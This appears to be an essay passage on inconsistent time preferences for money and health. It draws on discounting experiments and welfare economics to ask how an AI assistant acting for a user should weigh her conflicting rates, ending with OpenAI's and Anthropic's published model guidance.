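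A wait can also be divided into shorter periods. Daniel Read asked people about a delay of 24 months and about the three eight-month periods within it. The rates for the shorter periods, compounded, came to more than the rate for the whole. Suppose a saver wants 15 percent interest on an eight-month deposit, which compounds to 52 percent over two years, but would accept 40 percent on a two-year deposit. An assistant that decided every eight months whether to renew her deposit would turn down terms equivalent to 45 percent over two years, which she would have accepted if it had asked her about the two years as a whole.

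### Weeks of health and dollars

At the average discount rates (k) in Hardisty and Weber's second study, $250 now was worth as much as $395 in a year, and 12 weeks of better health now were worth as much as 21.2 weeks a year later. Suppose one user has both rates and values 12 weeks of better health at $250, both now and next year. If she converts $395 next year directly into health next year, it is worth 19.0 weeks. If she converts it through today's values, it is worth $250 today, or 12 weeks of health today, which equals 21.2 weeks next year.

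An assistant that acted on all of these values could trade away her health without her objecting to any step. It could exchange 21.2 healthy weeks next year for 12 now, the 12 weeks for $250, the $250 for $395 next year, and the $395 for 19.0 healthy weeks that year. She would then have 11 percent less health than she started with, and after six rounds she would have lost about half. Nobody can sell weeks of health this directly, but overtime, insurance and the choice of a clinic all involve exchanging some health for money.

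One way to make the values consistent is to let the price of a healthy week change over time. If a healthy week is worth $20.83 to her now and $18.60 next year, then $395 and 21.2 weeks are equally good next year and her preferences no longer form a circle. But a fall of 11 percent in a year is hard to explain, because rising incomes should make health worth more money over time, as Freeman and Groom assumed in their review for the Treasury. The median rates that Attema and colleagues found in Paris imply a rise of about 4 percent a year. So whether health seems to lose or gain value against money depends on which experiment the assistant relies on.

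The problem may also come from treating 21.2 weeks as 1.77 times as good as 12. If each further week adds a little less, as in the earlier example with the 0.8 power, 21.2 weeks are worth $395 instead of $442, and the contradiction disappears without any change over time. A single discount function would then fit both answers. This is the best case for adding a value function, because each option has one present value and no series of exchanges can leave the user worse off by her own standards. But the assistant would have to know the right exponent, which Hardisty and Weber didn't measure.

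Averaging her rates also prevents the circle, but it replaces both of her answers with one she never gave. Separate rates are safe only if the assistant also keeps track of the price they imply for each year.

Using the market rate for money doesn't solve the problem by itself. At 3 percent, $250 grows to $257.50 in a year. If the user values that as much as 21.2 weeks of better health next year, each week must be worth only $12.12 to her then, 42 percent less than today. The assistant can ask her whether better health will really be worth so much less to her next year. If she thinks it won't, her answer about the 21.2 weeks is probably a poor guide to what she wants, and the assistant should ask again about an actual treatment.

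### Market rates, questions and rules

For someone with savings, using the market rate is the best of these policies for decisions about money. If the user in the first section earns 3 percent on her savings, the assistant should wait for the client's payment whenever it will exceed $257.50, and it should pay the $250 parking fine now, since paying $300 in a year would cost her more. If she has credit card debt at 20 percent, the client would have to offer more than $300 to make waiting worthwhile, and the two ways of paying the fine would cost her the same. The assistant doesn't need her 35 percent rate for either decision.

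She said that she would give up $337.50 next year for $250 now, but the assistant can give her both by turning down the client's $250 and moving $250 from her savings to her current account the same day. If the assistant waits for the larger payment without making the transfer, it makes her wait when she would rather not. If she has no savings and can't borrow, the assistant should go by how badly she needs the money now.

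People sometimes turn down more money even when someone explains the arithmetic. Loewenstein and Nachum Sicherman asked people to choose between wages that rose from $23,000 to $27,000 and wages that fell from $27,000 to $23,000. Both options paid the same total, but the falling wages paid more early on, and the researchers told respondents that they could spend more every year by saving the difference. At 3 percent interest, the gain is worth about $560. Respondents still preferred rising wages. Frederick and colleagues suggest that respondents may have doubted that they would save enough, or may have disliked what a falling wage seemed to mean. An assistant could address the first problem by doing the saving for them, but it couldn't change how they feel about a falling wage.

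Where there is no market to go by, the assistant has to ask the person, and it should ask about the delay that matters. In an experiment by Shane Frederick, 228 people imagined a job with pleasant and unpleasant days. On average, they considered 20 extra good days this year as attractive as 21 next year or 40 in five years. Those answers imply a discount rate of 5 percent over one year and 15 percent a year over five. An assistant that applied the one-year rate to the five-year delay would ask for only about 26 days instead of the 40 they wanted.

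If the assistant asked the user about every choice, she would gain little from having it. A mistake about a single $15 offer costs her about $14 at the market rate, which is hardly worth an interruption. The wording of the question would also affect her answer, as it did in Read and colleagues' experiments. She can instead set a rule once, such as always waiting if the return is above 20 percent and she has $500 in her account. Before she agrees to the rule, the assistant should show her what it would do over a year, in dollars and as an interest rate.

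People do set rules for themselves, with mixed success. Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch let some students choose their own deadlines for three papers, with a penalty of 1 percent for each day late. The students could have made all three due at the end of the term, but many chose earlier dates. Few spaced the dates evenly, and those who didn't did worse in the course than students with evenly spaced deadlines. So an assistant should be prepared to suggest a rule and revisit it later.

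Separate rates still help predict what she would choose if nobody intervened. When that prediction differs from the best choice at the market rate, and the amount is large enough to matter, the assistant has good reason to ask her about it. If neither she nor the developer decides anything in advance, the model falls back on its own tendency to wait, which varies between models.

### Are the differences mistakes?

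How far an assistant may depart from someone's choices depends on whether those choices are errors. Frederick and colleagues contrast discounting with the Linda problem, in which many people judge it more likely that a woman named Linda is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. On reflection, many of them see that this is impossible. People who discount small amounts more steeply than large ones usually don't see a mistake when they reflect on their choices. When respondents considered small and large amounts together, the gap between their discount rates even widened slightly, and the result was similar for gains and losses.

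The standard model also rules out some choices that seem sensible. Loewenstein and Prelec asked people to plan their Saturday dinners for five weeks. When the plan included one dinner at a fancy French restaurant, 89 percent preferred to have it in the third week rather than the first. When a lobster dinner was already fixed for the fifth week, only 51 percent preferred the third week for the French dinner. They apparently wanted to spread out the treats, and it would be odd for an assistant to correct them.

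But people may fail to see a mistake because nobody has shown them its consequences. The wage experiment is the best evidence against this explanation, since the researchers did point out the cost. In most of the experiments on amount, nobody told respondents that refusing to wait twenty times would cost them $300, or that a debtor could profit by splitting his debt. And few people would defend wanting a 10 percent return when an offer is described as an interest rate but 25 percent when the same return is given in dollars. An assistant therefore has more reason to respect a difference between someone's rates for money and health than a difference between their rates for two descriptions of the same payment.

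One might instead defend steep discounting with the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that a person's hopes, plans and ideals change over time, and that she can rationally care less about a later self who shares fewer of them. This is a serious argument for a positive discount rate, but it gives no reason to discount $15 more steeply than $3,000, or gains more steeply than losses. If a woman has little in common with the person she will be in twenty years, that person's pleasures and pains should both count for less. Measured rates also don't seem to reflect Parfit's reason, since Frederick found no relation between people's rates for money and how similar they felt to themselves five years earlier or later.

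In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel tried to judge people's welfare without deciding which of their conflicting choices reflects their real preference. They separate the options from the frame, which is any circumstance that affects the choice without changing the options. They count one option as clearly better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the frame.

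In an experiment by Loewenstein, people who expected a video recorder in a year would pay $54 on average to have it at once, while people who expected it at once wanted $126 to wait a year. If one person gave both answers, depending on when she expected the recorder, an assistant following Bernheim and Rangel would buy early delivery for less than $54 and refuse it at more than $126. Between those prices, her choices don't settle whether the assistant should buy it.

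One objection is that the method gives no answer where an assistant most needs one. If we treat the grouping of payments as a frame, the user who faces twenty $15 offers has no clear preference about any return between roughly 40 and 300 percent. Bernheim and Rangel can reply that they also allow an observer to set aside choices made by someone who misunderstood the options. For example, a person who forgets to compound the interest on a ten-year offer has made an error that an assistant can check and correct. Leaving out her choice narrows the range of unclear returns without anyone deciding how patient she ought to be. This helps less with the twenty offers, because the user may understand each one but not have added them up.

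In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent*, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden (2016) criticized the more ambitious idea that people have consistent preferences underneath their biases, which an economist could recover by removing the errors. They pointed out that psychologists have no account of how an inner agent with such preferences would work. Someone with perfect information, attention and self-control might still want cake more when it is at the front of the counter, without having reasoned badly. Likewise, $15 may feel like spending money and $300 like savings, however carefully she thinks about them.

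If they are right, an assistant that looks for the user's true discount rate may be looking for something that doesn't exist. The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that correcting mistakes doesn't require an inner agent. A friend who mentions a hidden fee to someone claims to know only that she would want to hear about it, not what her complete, consistent preferences are. His reply justifies telling the user what her choices add up to, but not choosing a rate for her once she knows.

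Sugden's alternative is to give people more opportunities to get what they want and let them choose, without asking whether their choices are consistent. That suits a shop better than an assistant, because a user delegates choices to an assistant to avoid making them all herself. But she can still choose the rule the assistant follows and change it when she likes, so the decision remains hers even if she would have answered the offers differently one at a time.

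### What OpenAI and Anthropic want from their models

OpenAI has written about the conflict between what a user wants now and what she may want later. In October 2026, it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised its public description of how its models should behave around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the part about immediate wishes. OpenAI wants its model to consider how a user might respond if she had more information, noticed a consequence she had missed or took time to think. For example, the model may point out that she might regret sending an angry email. But OpenAI warns against "substituting its own judgment" and doesn't want the model to act on its guess about what she will eventually decide.

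Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* to train Claude. The version published in January 2026 asks Claude to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as her immediate interests.

Under OpenAI's guidance, an assistant could tell the user with twenty offers that waiting would bring her $300 more and never leave her more than $180 short. If she still wanted the $15 each time, the assistant should take it.
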